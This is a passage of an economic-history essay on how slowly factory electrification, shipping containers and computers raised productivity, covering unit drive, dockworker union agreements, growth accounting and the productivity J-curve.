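David gives the same figure for 1899, when only 3% of American homes had electric light. He suggests that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

### From one engine to a motor for every machine

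In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove all the machinery. It turned iron or steel *line shafts*, about three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts connected these to shorter shafts, and more belts ran down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. A worker could stop one machine by moving its belt onto a loose pulley, but the shafts kept turning all day, however few machines were in use. Turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If a line shaft broke, a room of machines stopped until someone repaired it.

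Long shafts wasted a lot of power, so machines were best kept close to the engine. Builders made factories with many floors around it, as History News Network describes, and ran belts through holes in the ceilings that also let fires spread.

At first, owners put a motor where the engine had been. In 1895, a single motor in the basement of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms with electricity from a dam upriver. The mill gained a convenient source of power, but its shafts, belts and looms stayed where they were.

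During the 1890s, some manufacturers began to use *group drive*, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors, each turning an average of 122 feet of shafting. Managers could shut down one department while the others worked, or put departments in separate wings. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of the total. The machines in each group still had to line up along a shaft.

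*Unit drive* gave every machine its own motor and removed the shafts. Wires can go round corners and across a large building far more easily than shafts can, so a factory could spread out on a single floor. Its roof could be light because it had no shafting to hold up. Machines could stand in the order the work needed them. For example, a metal part could go straight from the lathe to the drill next to it, instead of crossing the building to a row of drills and coming back later. Cranes could travel overhead where the belts had been. A worker could also switch off one machine without leaving a shaft running unnecessarily, and a failed motor stopped only its own machine.

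Francis Crocker, an engineering professor, reported in 1901 that electric drive often raised a factory's output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. His evidence came from manufacturers who described their experiences at technical meetings, so it probably overrepresents successes.

Nobody collected national statistics on unit drive, but Devine concludes from other evidence that it became common only after the First World War. Machine tools had to change first, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer still found it hard to say whether group or unit drive was better without knowing the details of the job. Manufacturers also needed a cheap supply of power. In 1909 they generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities powered 57%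 of it.

The spread of unit drive also makes the adoption figures harder to interpret. A motor that drives one machine must be large enough for that machine's peak load, while a shared motor needs to cover only the group's average load plus a margin. Unit drive therefore often required five to seven times as much motor capacity. Suppose two identical factories each need 100 horsepower, and one uses a steam engine while the other uses a single electric motor. The electric share of capacity is 50%. If the electric factory switches to unit drive with 500 horsepower of motors, the share rises to 83%, although no additional machines run on electricity. The 78% figure for 1929 therefore probably overstates how much factory work depended on electric power.

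### The productivity surge of the 1920s

Between 1919 and 1929, the output of American manufacturing rose by 64%. Hours worked fell by 5% and capital rose by 8%, according to estimates by the economist John Kendrick that Devine reproduces. With the first section's weights of 60% for labour and 40% for capital, the changes in the two inputs cancel out, so total factor productivity also rose by 64%, or 5.1% a year.

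David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, give a similar figure of 5.3% a year, up from 0.2% in the previous decade. They also find that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause, and electrification is an obvious candidate. Between 1899 and 1909, capital grew faster than output in every major group of industries, but in the 1920s output grew faster than capital in nearly all of them. Output per unit of capital also tended to rise most in the industries that electrified most.

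But David and Wright argue that technology alone doesn't explain the surge. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this migration, and new laws then largely ended it. After 1920, the real hourly wage of industrial workers was 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. Reliable workers were especially valuable in an electrified factory with a continuous flow of work, because one person's absence could hold up everyone else. High investment in the 1920s also gave firms many chances to build new plants.

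Britain makes a useful comparison because manufacturing wages, adjusted for wholesale prices, grew by about 4.5% a year in both countries between 1913 and 1924. British factories electrified too, and capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group between 1924 and 1937. Yet total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year in that period, up from 0.6% before the war. The British gain also came later. Parliament set up a national electricity board only in 1926, most of the national grid was built between 1929 and 1933, and productivity grew faster in the 1930s than in the late 1920s.

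David and Wright suggest that American firms responded more strongly because they had long experience of paying high wages and could hire high-school graduates who learned new routines quickly. This is plausible, but in the 1920s Britain was also losing export markets and had an overvalued currency, so we can't tell from the comparison how much schooling or management mattered. The comparison does show that motors and higher wages together were not enough to produce growth of 5% a year.

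Evidence from individual factories also suggests that electrification caused only part of the productivity growth of the 1920s. Damron (2025), in *Gains from Factory Electrification*, used state reports on 714 North Carolina cotton mills from 1905 to 1926 to compare the change in each mill's productivity when it electrified with the change at mills that did not. Electrification raised output per worker by 10% and total factor productivity by 9%. A 9% gain at every American factory during the 1920s would account for only about a sixth of the decade's productivity growth.

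Other studies that Damron cites attribute between a quarter and a half of that growth to electrification. The estimates may differ partly because cotton mills had less to gain than, say, car factories, and because comparing the same mills over time misses the advantages of a new building designed for electric power.

### Why owners kept their steam engines

An owner with a working steam plant had already paid for it and couldn't get most of the money back, so it made sense to compare the running cost of the old plant with the full cost of a new one, including interest and depreciation. Someone starting a new business had to pay for a plant whether it was steam or electric.

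In this invented example, a new electric plant costs $300,000 to build and a new steam plant costs $280,000. Interest and depreciation on each plant come to 10% of its construction cost per year.

| Yearly cost | Keep the old steam plant | Build an electric plant | Build a steam plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | $70,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Fuel, repairs and other running costs | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
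| Interest and depreciation | $0 | $30,000 | $28,000 |
| Total | $100,000 | $110,000 | $128,000 |

A new factory owner should build an electric plant, which is $18,000 a year cheaper than a new steam plant. An owner who already has a steam engine should keep it, even though an electric plant would cut running costs by a fifth. Both owners know about electric power and expect the same savings from it.

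Replacing the old plant becomes cheaper than keeping it if the old plant needs more than $10,000 a year in extra repairs, or if interest and depreciation fall below 6.7% of the building cost. It also becomes cheaper if wages rise by 60% and building costs stay the same, because the old plant then costs $142,000 a year and the electric one $140,000. A wage increase like that of the 1910s could therefore have led many owners to replace their plants at about the same time, which would fit David and Wright's account of the surge.

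Owners could also replace only the engine with an electric motor, which was much cheaper than rebuilding but brought few of the benefits. Devine mentions a shoe factory in Maine where an electric motor turned the old line shafts until 1962. Some utilities tried to make a better conversion affordable. In 1905, for example, Detroit Edison offered to lend manufacturers motors and install them for free.

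David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to the cost of replacing plants that still worked. Devine reports that few manufacturers would write off equipment early, so utilities had more success with firms that were putting up new buildings. Damron finds that steam-powered mills were more likely to electrify than water-powered ones, and he attributes this to the money the owners of water-powered mills had already spent on equipment. Water power was also cheap to run once the wheel and dam were in place, which by the arithmetic above was another good reason to keep it.

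### Doubts about the standard account

Factories electrified slowly partly because owners waited for old plants to wear out, and partly because many owners couldn't have switched easily. In industries other than textiles, Damron finds that factories within 30 kilometres of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to use electricity than those more than 70 kilometres away, but factories between 30 and 70 kilometres away were not. Large parts of North Carolina were far from any transmission line, so factories there would have had to generate their own power. Corporations were also more likely to electrify than partnerships or individual owners, perhaps because they could raise money more easily. But most of that difference disappears once Damron accounts for how much capital each factory had, so it is weak evidence about access to finance.

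The evidence that factories had to reorganise to benefit from electricity is also indirect. Damron rules out several other explanations for the mills' gains. Electrified mills were no more likely to run night shifts, their products were no more valuable for the amount of cotton used, and extra machinery and power explain little of the improvement. He infers that a better layout was responsible, but the state reports don't record where the machines stood. Fully electrified mills were much more productive than partly electrified ones, which fits his explanation, but that comparison doesn't adjust for lasting differences between mills, so better managers could account for some of the gap.

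The need to reorganise is therefore a better explanation of why a factory could gain little from installing motors than of why so few factories had them in 1899. In the early years, the supply of power and the design of the machines were probably at least as important.

Ristuccia and Solomou (2010), in *General Purpose Technologies and Economic Growth*, challenge this account of how electrification affected productivity. A general-purpose technology is one that is used in many industries, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Many economic models predict that such a technology will first slow productivity growth, while firms learn and rebuild, and later speed it up. Ristuccia and Solomou looked for this pattern in the manufacturing records of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, using a statistical method that separates long-term trends from temporary swings.

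Researchers found no early slowdown caused by electrification in any of the five countries they studied. In the United States, the trend in output per worker began to accelerate around 1909, when electric motors provided only a quarter of factory power capacity, and most of the extra growth in the 1920s was temporary. Britain, France and Germany used similar amounts of electricity per factory worker, but Britain's productivity gain came mainly in the 1930s, France's came in the 1920s, and Germany had no lasting acceleration.

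The differences between countries are strong evidence against a fixed delay between electrification and growth. The claim about the 1920s is less secure. The swings that Ristuccia and Solomou identify last about 20 years, and their American data cover only about 60, which makes a recurring swing hard to tell from a single surge. David and Wright reject the idea that the war and its aftermath caused the surge, because trend growth in output per hour rose from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–1929. But comparing two such short periods can't rule out a 20-year swing.

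The two pairs also disagree about whether Britain caught up. David and Wright write that electric power was about as widespread in British manufacturing as in American by the end of the 1930s. Ristuccia and Solomou find that American factories used about three times as much electricity per worker as European ones for most of the interwar period. Both could be right, because electricity's share of power capacity shows how far it had replaced steam, while electricity per worker is closer to a measure of how intensively factories used it. A country can run nearly all its machines on electricity and still use fewer or smaller machines per worker. British manufacturers also paid about 50% more for electricity in 1935.

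### Quantities an estimator can carry over

In the table, the adoption lag starts in 1883, with the first factory motor, and the productivity lag starts in 1899, when motors were approaching 5% of capacity.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag to 5% of capacity | at least 16 years | measured capacity |
| Adoption lag to 25% | about 26 years | measured capacity |
| Adoption lag to 50% | about 35 years | interpolated between 1909 and 1919 |
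| Productivity lag if growth accelerated after 1919 | 20 years | David and Wright's dating |
| Productivity lag if growth accelerated from 1909 | 10 years | Ristuccia and Solomou's dating |
| Productivity gain in a cotton mill that electrified | 9% | Damron's statistical estimate |

Between 1909 and 1929, the electric share followed a logistic curve with a growth constant of about 0.12 a year, less than half the 0.3 in the first section's illustration. At that rate, adoption takes about 37 years to rise from 10% to 90%. North Carolina's cotton mills, many of which were new, adopted electricity faster. The share using at least some electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926.

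The 35-year lag would be a poor default for another technology because it combines several delays. The delay from replacing old plants can be estimated separately. Suppose all new capacity is electric and owners replace old plants only when they wear out. If total capacity grows at rate g and old plants wear out at rate δ, the share of capacity still using the old technology after t years is exp(−(g + δ)·t). This share falls to half after 0.693 / (g + δ) years.

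If an industry grows 3% a year and 4% of its plant wears out each year, both figures chosen for illustration, new plants make up half of its capacity after 10 years. Without growth, this takes 17 years. On these assumptions, even a complete refusal to scrap working plants would explain no more than half of the 35 years. Much of the rest was spent developing suitable motors and machine tools and bringing cheap electricity to factories. Another technology would repeat those delays only if it lacked the equivalent equipment and supplies. Whether AI requires similar rebuilding is a separate question.

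## The shipping container and the dockworkers

Factory owners who kept their steam engines mostly did so because replacing them cost too much. The shipping container, a standard metal box that cranes can move between ships, trains and trucks, also faced opposition from unionised dockworkers, whose jobs it threatened. Containers still spread quickly by historical standards. The unions could not stop them but obtained money and job guarantees for their members.

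### Loading a ship by hand

Before containers, most manufactured goods travelled as *break-bulk* cargo, in separate crates, sacks and barrels. Dockworkers, or longshoremen, stacked crates on a sling, which a winch lowered into the ship's hold for other men to unpack and stow (*A Gamble That Changed the World*, Los Angeles Times). Ships often spent two-thirds of their time in port, and theft was common.

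Moving goods through ports often cost more than shipping them across the ocean. Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller (2015), in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade*, cite a 1964 estimate of the cost of sending a truckload of medicine from Chicago to Nancy, France. Port costs made up 49% of the total, the ocean crossing 24%, and land transport the rest.

Malcom McLean, the owner of an American trucking company, wanted to put the body of a truck on a ship without unpacking it. On 26 April 1956, a crane in Newark, New Jersey, lifted 58 aluminium truck bodies onto his converted oil tanker, the *Ideal-X*. Trucks collected them in Houston five days later, according to the historian Marc Levinson (2017).

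Levinson's book *The Box* gives the cost of loading as $5.83 a ton for break-bulk cargo and 15.8 cents a ton for the *Ideal-X*, a 37-fold difference, according to a writer quoted by Hicks in *Innovations in transportation*. The Geography of Transport Systems, in *First Containership, Ideal-X, 1956*, attributes the figures to McLean, who was comparing his ship with a medium-sized conventional one. They are therefore a businessman's estimates for his own invention, and they cover only loading. If every port cost in the medicine example had fallen by the same proportion, the door-to-door cost would have fallen by 47%.

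The measured savings are smaller still. Coşar and Demir (2018), in *Shipping inside the Box*, estimate that containers cut variable shipping costs by 16% to 22% at the median distance between countries. Containers have higher initial costs but cost less for each additional mile, so they save most on long routes.

### What had to change besides the box

The *Ideal-X* relied on cranes designed for other work. The first purpose-built container crane began operating in January 1959. It could load a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, or 400 tons an hour, more than 40 times the average for a gang of dockworkers. Faster loading made bigger ships worthwhile, because they no longer had to sit in port for weeks. The average ship in British and European service more than doubled in size between 1965 and 1970–71.

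Container ships needed deeper water than earlier ships, so Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua (2018), in *The Local Impact of Containerization*, use the depth of ports before containers to separate the effect of a container port from growth that would have happened anyway. They find that American counties near container ports grew by an additional 70% between 1950 and 2010, mostly in places that started with few people.

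Companies also had to agree on the size of the box. According to MarineLink, the first ships built only for containers carried 35-foot boxes, the longest that American highway rules allowed, while Matson, a Pacific shipping line, used 24-foot ones. In 1961 the US Federal Maritime Board set standard lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet, and limited its construction subsidies to ships designed for them. The International Organization for Standardization adopted those lengths and some smaller European ones in 1964, and agreed rules for strength and lifting in 1965. *Diffusion of Containerization* (Rua, 2014) dates the approval of the international standard to 1967, after six years of talks. With common sizes and fittings, a shipper could rent a box from a leasing company and expect cranes at both ends to lift it.

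The railways adapted too, and in 1967 eleven European countries formed a joint container company, Intercontainer. Trains could now bring boxes from far inland, so ships didn't have to call near every factory. Ships sailing from Europe to Australia loaded at 11 ports in 1965 but at only three by 1972.

Forecasters in the 1960s generally assumed that existing trade would gradually move into containers, and few foresaw the new trade that cheaper and more reliable transport would create.

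### How fast containers spread

Containers reached half of all countries within 20 years of the *Ideal-X*'s voyage, according to Rua. Trucks took 35 years, air freight 42, cars 44 and freight railways 79. By 1983, almost 90% of the 145 countries in Rua's data had a container port. Bernhofen and colleagues count 122 of 157 countries, or 78%, by the same year, but their sample differs and they also count railway depots.

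Containers spread mostly after the standards were set. Until 1965, only the United States and Australia used them, and only for domestic trade. International services began in 1966, and 68 countries had adopted containers by 1977. Reaching roughly half of countries therefore took about 21 years from the first voyage, but 11 from the first international service. Trade links mattered as well as income. India, Nigeria and Peru built container ports before 1971, when many richer countries had none, and Rua finds that countries trading heavily with the United States tended to adopt sooner.

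A country counts as an adopter once it has one container port, however little cargo passes through it. The share of cargo in containers rose much more slowly than the share of countries with a port, and accelerated only after half of the countries had one. Rua suggests that exporters faced fixed costs of their own, which leasing and services for part-loads later reduced.

Some countries adopted containers much faster. In Britain, the share of suitable seaborne goods carried in containers rose from 20% in 1967 to about 80% in 1973. In Japan, it rose from 20% in 1970 to more than 80% by the late 1970s. These figures exclude goods that didn't fit the containers of 1968, so they are higher than the share of all cargo would be. American factories, by comparison, took about 35 years to get half of their power capacity from electric motors.

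### How much trade containers created

Bernhofen and colleagues made the first attempt to measure the effect of containers on world trade. They followed trade in about 500 products between pairs of countries from 1962 to 1990 and recorded when both countries in each pair had container facilities. They then compared trade growth within these pairs with growth within pairs where at least one country lacked the facilities. Among the pairs with container facilities, they also tested whether trade grew faster in goods that fitted into containers, according to a 1968 German engineering study, than in goods that did not.

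| Comparison | Countries | Estimated rise in trade |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with and without containers, after 15 years | 22 industrialised | 1,240% |
| Pairs with and without containers, after 15 years | All 157 | about 900% |
| Goods that fit and goods that don't, within 5 years | 22 industrialised | 17.4% |
| Goods that fit and goods that don't, after 10–15 years | All 157 | 14.1% |

The 1,240% estimate is an average over individual product flows, most of them small, in which a flow worth $50,000 counts as much as one worth $50 million. It can't be the container's contribution to world trade, which grew only about sevenfold in total between the early 1960s and 1990.

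The growth in trade may also not be an effect of containers, because countries whose trade was already growing fast had more reason to build container ports. Bernhofen and colleagues tested whether trade between a pair of countries was growing faster even before the pair adopted containers. Across all countries, it was. For the industrialised countries, it was not in the main version of the test, but that result did not hold in every alternative version. Bernhofen and colleagues advise caution about reading these estimates as causal.

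They have more confidence in the comparison between products, because it is hard to think of another cause that would have favoured only goods that fit in a container. But that comparison leaves out any benefit that all goods shared, such as better railways and less crowded docks, so 17% is probably too low. Coşar and Demir's 2017 version of *Shipping inside the Box* estimates that Turkish and American exports by sea would be about two-thirds of their present level without containers. Containers would then have raised those exports by about 50%, which seems a more sensible starting figure than 1,240%.

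### The bargain on the West Coast

On the American West Coast, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) decided early to sell its work rules rather than defend them. In 1957, a union committee warned that refusing to negotiate could provoke a fight the union might lose (Monaco and Olsson, 2005, *Labor at the Ports*).

The result was the *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) between the union and the Pacific Maritime Association, which represented employers. Employers could bring in machinery, change working methods and hire only the men a job needed. They no longer had to pay dockworkers to handle the same cargo several times. The union kept a ban on speeding up individual workers and a minimum gang size for break-bulk cargo, but its members had to keep working while arbitrators settled most disputes.

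In return, employers agreed to pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, for a total of $29 million. Monaco and Olsson report that the fund guaranteed 35 hours of work or pay a week and financed early retirement from age 62. The guarantee covered only fully registered men, and only hours lost to new methods, not to a slump in trade. If the fund ran short, all benefits would shrink in proportion, so employers knew the most they would have to pay.

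Monaco and Olsson cite an estimate that the employers gained $120 million in productivity, about four times what they paid. The employers contributed roughly $345 a year per registered dockworker.

| West Coast docks | 1960 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered dockworkers | 14,500 | 8,400 |
| Tons handled per hour of work | 0.837 | 5.498 |
| Cost per ton | $4.94 | $3.60 |

Tons handled per hour grew at a continuous rate of 9.4% a year, doubling every 7.4 years. The cost per ton fell even though hourly wages roughly quadrupled. At 1980 productivity, about 2,200 people working the same hours could have handled all of 1960's cargo. The docks still employed 8,400 people because cargo had grown so much, and the ILWU could not have counted on that growth when it signed.

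Despite the agreement, West Coast dockworkers went on strike in July 1971 and closed the ports for a total of 134 days, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975*. By then the dispute was over who would pack and unpack the containers. The ILWU wanted the work for its own members, but warehouse workers in another union, the Teamsters, were doing much of it. The settlement put a tax of $1 a ton on containers that outsiders packed within 50 miles of a port. It also guaranteed fully registered dockworkers 36 hours' pay a week, with the employers' total liability capped at $5.2 million a year. A federal judge ruled the tax illegal in May 1972, but the pay guarantee stayed in place.

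### Guaranteed income on the East Coast

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, resisted for longer. In 1958 its New York members refused to handle containers that non-members had packed. They relented for companies already using containers, after employers promised that nobody would lose a job during the contract. Two years later, arbitrators ordered New York employers to pay the workers a royalty of 35 cents to $1 per ton of container cargo, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972). If McLean's loading costs were right, the royalty equalled 6% to 18% of the saving.

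Employers also wanted smaller gangs. The ILA agreed to cut the standard gang from 20 men to 17 by October 1967, in a contract that New York dockworkers accepted in 1965 after first rejecting it and striking. The contract guaranteed eligible men 1,600 hours of work or pay a year. A two-month strike in New York ended in 1969 with a guarantee of 2,080 hours a year, or 40 hours a week. The ILA also won a rule that its members must load and unload containers of mixed freight travelling to or from places within 50 miles of the port.

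Repacking a container at the dock removes much of the benefit of using one. The National Labor Relations Board ruled against the 50-mile rule in 1975. After a long legal fight, employers agreed in 1989 to a fund for workers who would lose their jobs when the rule ended.

The income guarantee made surplus workers expensive, so employers stopped adding to the workforce. Monaco and Olsson write that no longshoremen were hired between 1964 and 1977. The adjustment therefore also hurt people who might otherwise have found work on the docks. Strike reports give a rough idea of the decline. About 70,000 men walked out on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts in 1959, and about 46,000 in 1968. In 1986, union members in the Gulf ports gave up the guarantee and took pay cuts of $3 to $5 an hour. By then, non-union firms were competing for cargo that didn't travel in containers.

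Ports that were slow to invest in containers lost trade to faster-moving rivals. New York and London were reluctant to spend heavily on an unproven technology. Newark took business from New York, and Oakland took it from San Francisco. London and Liverpool, which had handled most British trade for centuries, lost their lead to Tilbury and Felixstowe. Money, deep water and room for containers probably mattered more than avoiding unions, since the ILA also represented dockworkers in Newark and the ILWU those in Oakland.

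There is little sign that American dockworkers delayed containers by many years. Their strikes closed ports for weeks or months, while agreeing an international standard took six years, and containers began to spread rapidly between countries in the middle of the disputes. The unions had much more influence over who gained from containers and how quickly jobs disappeared.

### The dispute over automated cranes

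Dockworkers now worry about machines that move containers with fewer people or none. West Coast contracts already allow these machines, as the Pacific Maritime Association (2019) argued during a dispute over automation at Pier 400 in Los Angeles, citing the 1960 agreement as a precedent. The first West Coast contract after the COVID-19 pandemic specified how many mechanics automated terminals must employ. According to S&P Global, the ILWU had less success offsetting its past concessions on automation.

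The ILA had rejected even partial automation. In October 2024, 45,000 of its members went on strike for three days, and cargo backed up at 36 ports. They returned to work after employers offered a 62% pay rise over six years, an average of 8.3% a year, which would take the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. The offer depended on the two sides agreeing about automation by 15 January 2025.

They reached a deal a week before the deadline. A source familiar with the talks told Fortune (2025) that ports would have more freedom to introduce new technology but would have to hire new workers when they did, and that the deal ruled out full automation. The law firm Husch Blackwell describes a framework for introducing semi-automated cranes that run on rails. According to the ILA's announcement, nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract in February 2025. It runs until 30 September 2030.

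ILA president Harold Daggett said the contract gave "full protections against automation", though The Maritime Executive noted that he gave no details. FreightWaves reports that the contract allows limited automation equipment, linked to job guarantees. If so, the union gave up its complete ban in return for a say in how many people work alongside the machines.

A hiring requirement can slow the adoption of new machines without banning them. Suppose a $4 million crane replaces three workers who each cost $200,000 a year, so it pays for itself in 6.7 years. If the port must hire one new worker at the same cost, the payback time rises to 10 years, and some ports will keep the crane they have.

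## Computers and the delayed gain in productivity

Computers took decades to have a visible effect on national productivity, whereas containers cut the cost of loading a ship from the first voyage. Computers are still the closest precedent for copyable labour, because firms could already copy software at almost no cost. Hardware was also getting cheaper. *Raising the Speed Limit* (Jorgenson and Stiroh, 2000) reports that computer prices fell by 15% a year from 1990 to 1995 and by nearly 28% a year from 1995 to 1998. At the later rate, prices halve about every 25 months, close to the pace Hanson assumes for his machine workers.

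Yet growth in rich countries did not speed up for long. Syverson (2022) notes in a talk, *The Productivity J-Curve*, that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. In Australia, for example, it fell from 2.2% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.2% in 2005–2021.

Software as a whole always cost more than copying it did. American firms bought packaged programs, but they also paid consultants to write custom software and had their own employees write more, often for a single customer or office. Jorgenson and Stiroh find that software prices fell more slowly than hardware prices.

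### From the machine room to every desk

Businesses began to buy computers in the 1950s. These were large machines in air-conditioned rooms, and only specialists could run them. By 2000, secretaries, factory workers and shipping clerks had computers at their desks, and manufacturers were putting microprocessors into cars and even greeting cards, according to David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

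For most of that time, productivity grew more slowly than it had before. In July 1987, during the personal computer boom, the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this puzzle the *Solow paradox*.

The table shows growth in American output per hour. The later figures come from an article for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), a research organisation, by Chad Syverson, the economist who gave the 2022 talk.

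| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–72 | 3.1% | David |
| 1972–88 | 1.3% | David |
| 1988–96 | 0.8% | David |
| 1995–2004 | nearly 3.0% | Economic Innovation Group |
| 2010s | about 1.5% | Economic Innovation Group |

The sources use different editions of the statistics, which matters most for the early 1990s. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, Oliner and Sichel (2000) used data the government had revised in October 1999 and put growth in the first half of the decade at 1.6% a year, twice David's figure for a largely overlapping period.

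The revival therefore came about 40 years after firms bought their first computers and lasted about ten years. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, find that information technology still contributed significantly to productivity growth after 2004, but less than in the previous decade. *Will history repeat itself?*, a comment on their paper, points out that productivity growth also slowed partway through electrification and later accelerated again. Computers did not produce a second acceleration before the COVID-19 pandemic, though productivity growth has been about 2.2% a year since mid-2022.

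### How much computers added to growth

*Growth accounting* divides output growth among the inputs. An input's contribution is its growth rate multiplied by its share of income. Nobody can observe computers' share of income, so Oliner and Sichel estimate it from what a computer must earn to be worth buying.

In 1997 a personal computer had to earn its owner about 68% of its value a year. About 30% covered depreciation, another 34% made up for the falling price of computers, and about 4% was the net return required of any asset. A $1,000 machine therefore had to earn $680 in a year, and computers worth 2% of a year's output would earn about 1.4% of income.

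By Oliner and Sichel's estimate, computer hardware earned about 1.4% of income in the first half of the 1990s, while the stock of hardware grew by about 17% a year. Hardware therefore added 1.4% of 17%, or about a quarter of a percentage point, to annual growth. If the number of workers had grown that fast, the contribution would have been about ten points, because labour earns 60% of income.

In the second half of the 1990s, business investment in computers more than quadrupled, and hardware's contribution to growth rose to about 0.6 percentage points a year. Including software and communication equipment, the contribution of IT capital rose from about 0.5 points to 1.1. Jorgenson and Stiroh get somewhat lower figures, partly because they count housing and consumer durables in output, which makes computers a smaller share of the total. They estimate that hardware added less than 0.1 points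 a year in 1959–73 and 0.46 in 1995–98, when software and communication equipment added another 0.30.

Growth in output per hour rose by about one percentage point from the first half of the 1990s to the second. Oliner and Sichel attribute almost half a point of this to firms giving their workers more IT equipment and software. Another quarter of a point came from manufacturers becoming more efficient at making computers and the chips inside them. IT therefore accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration.

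The economist Robert Gordon thought that making computers had raised trend productivity growth but using them had not. By his figures, computer makers' productivity growth rose from 25% to 35% a year, while their share of business output rose from 0.9% to 1.5%. Multiplying each growth rate by the matching share gives an increase of 0.3 percentage points in national productivity growth. In his 1999 paper, this was the entire increase left after he adjusted for the business cycle and for changes in how statisticians measured prices.

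Jorgenson and Stiroh's industry data partly support Gordon. Finance, insurance and property firms bought a great deal of IT, but their productivity grew slowly, and there was little evidence that progress in making computers spilled over to the firms that used them. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, however, describes a consensus emerging from later research that both making and using IT had contributed substantially to the revival.

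Growth accounting can't establish how useful the computers were, because it assumes that firms invest sensibly and that every kind of capital earns the same net return. If a firm bought computers and never switched them on, the method would still count them as earning 68% of their value.

A different assumption can reverse the result. Michael Kiley, an economist at the Federal Reserve, assumed that installing new computers disrupts a firm's other work, and found that hardware had reduced growth since the mid-1970s. In his model, hardware adds about half a percentage point a year to growth, but only after the investment boom ends. Oliner and Sichel object that many of the costs of this disruption continue after the boom, because even old computer systems need constant support. Their objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the costs were small during the boom.

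### Why the gain took so long

Oliner and Sichel had argued since 1994 that the apparent paradox came from unrealistic expectations. Computers were still a small part of the capital stock, so even rapid growth in their number could not add much to economic growth. This explains why computers failed to speed up growth, but David points out that it doesn't explain why other sources of growth weakened. Total factor productivity grew by about 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

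Several economists blamed the slowdown in productivity growth on computers, because firms in the 1970s took a long time to learn to use them. Others doubted that learning could have had so large an effect. They seem to have the better case, given how few computers firms had at the time.

Poor measurement is another possible explanation. Statisticians find it hard to measure what a bank or an insurer produces, and David expected new products to make the problem worse. But a constant error would not change the growth rate. Measurement could explain the record only if it worsened in the 1970s, improved around 1995 and worsened again after 2004.

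David himself thought the gain was delayed because a new general-purpose technology needs new skills, forms of organisation, regulations and habits, which usually take decades to develop. Firms also spend money on ideas that fail. He thought enthusiasts suffered from "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, seeing the distant benefits clearly but not the obstacles just ahead. The 1995–2004 revival fits his account, but he had to leave the length of the delay so open that many other histories would have fitted it too.

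Data on individual firms give the idea firmer support. In a 2003 paper, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt compared 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Over one year, computers contributed about as much to a firm's output as their cost would suggest, but over five to seven years they contributed up to five times as much. Brynjolfsson and Hitt inferred that firms were also investing in slower changes, such as reorganising their work, which eventually raised output.

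Errors in counting a firm's computers could explain part of the difference, because they obscure a one-year change more than a seven-year one. Well-run firms may also have bought more computers and grown faster for other reasons. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that computers were useless until 1995.

### How training and redesign distort the figures

Statisticians count a new office building as output. But when a firm pays employees to redesign how the office works, statisticians count the wages as a cost and usually record no output, even though the new design will be useful for years. As a result, measured productivity is too low while firms are making these investments and can be too high once they are using them, a pattern called the *productivity J-curve*.

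Suppose a mail-order firm has 100 employees who produce $10 million of output a year. It installs new software, and for two years ten of the employees train their colleagues and redesign how the firm handles orders. The other 90 produce $9 million a year. In the third year everyone returns to ordinary work, and the new system helps them produce $11 million. (The example leaves out the cost of the software.)

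| | Measured output | Training and redesign | Measured productivity (start = 100) | Corrected productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | $10 million | none | 100 | 100 |
| Years 1 and 2 | $9 million a year | $1 million a year | 90 | 100 |
| Year 3 | $11 million | none | 110 | 106 |

The corrected figure for the first two years includes the training and redesign as output. In the third year, the firm uses $2 million worth of new know-how. If interest and wear on this know-how come to 20% a year, it adds $0.4 million to the $10 million of labour input. Dividing the $11 million of output by $10.4 million of input gives a productivity gain of 6%. The official figures would show a 10% fall followed by a 22% rise.

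If the software changed so often that ten people were always busy with redesign, measured output would settle at $9.9 million. Installing the software would appear to have lowered the firm's productivity.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) applies this reasoning to American data. Its corrected level of total factor productivity is 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above at the end of 2017. Software accounts for more of the effect than hardware. The version published in 2021 keeps the 15.9% figure.

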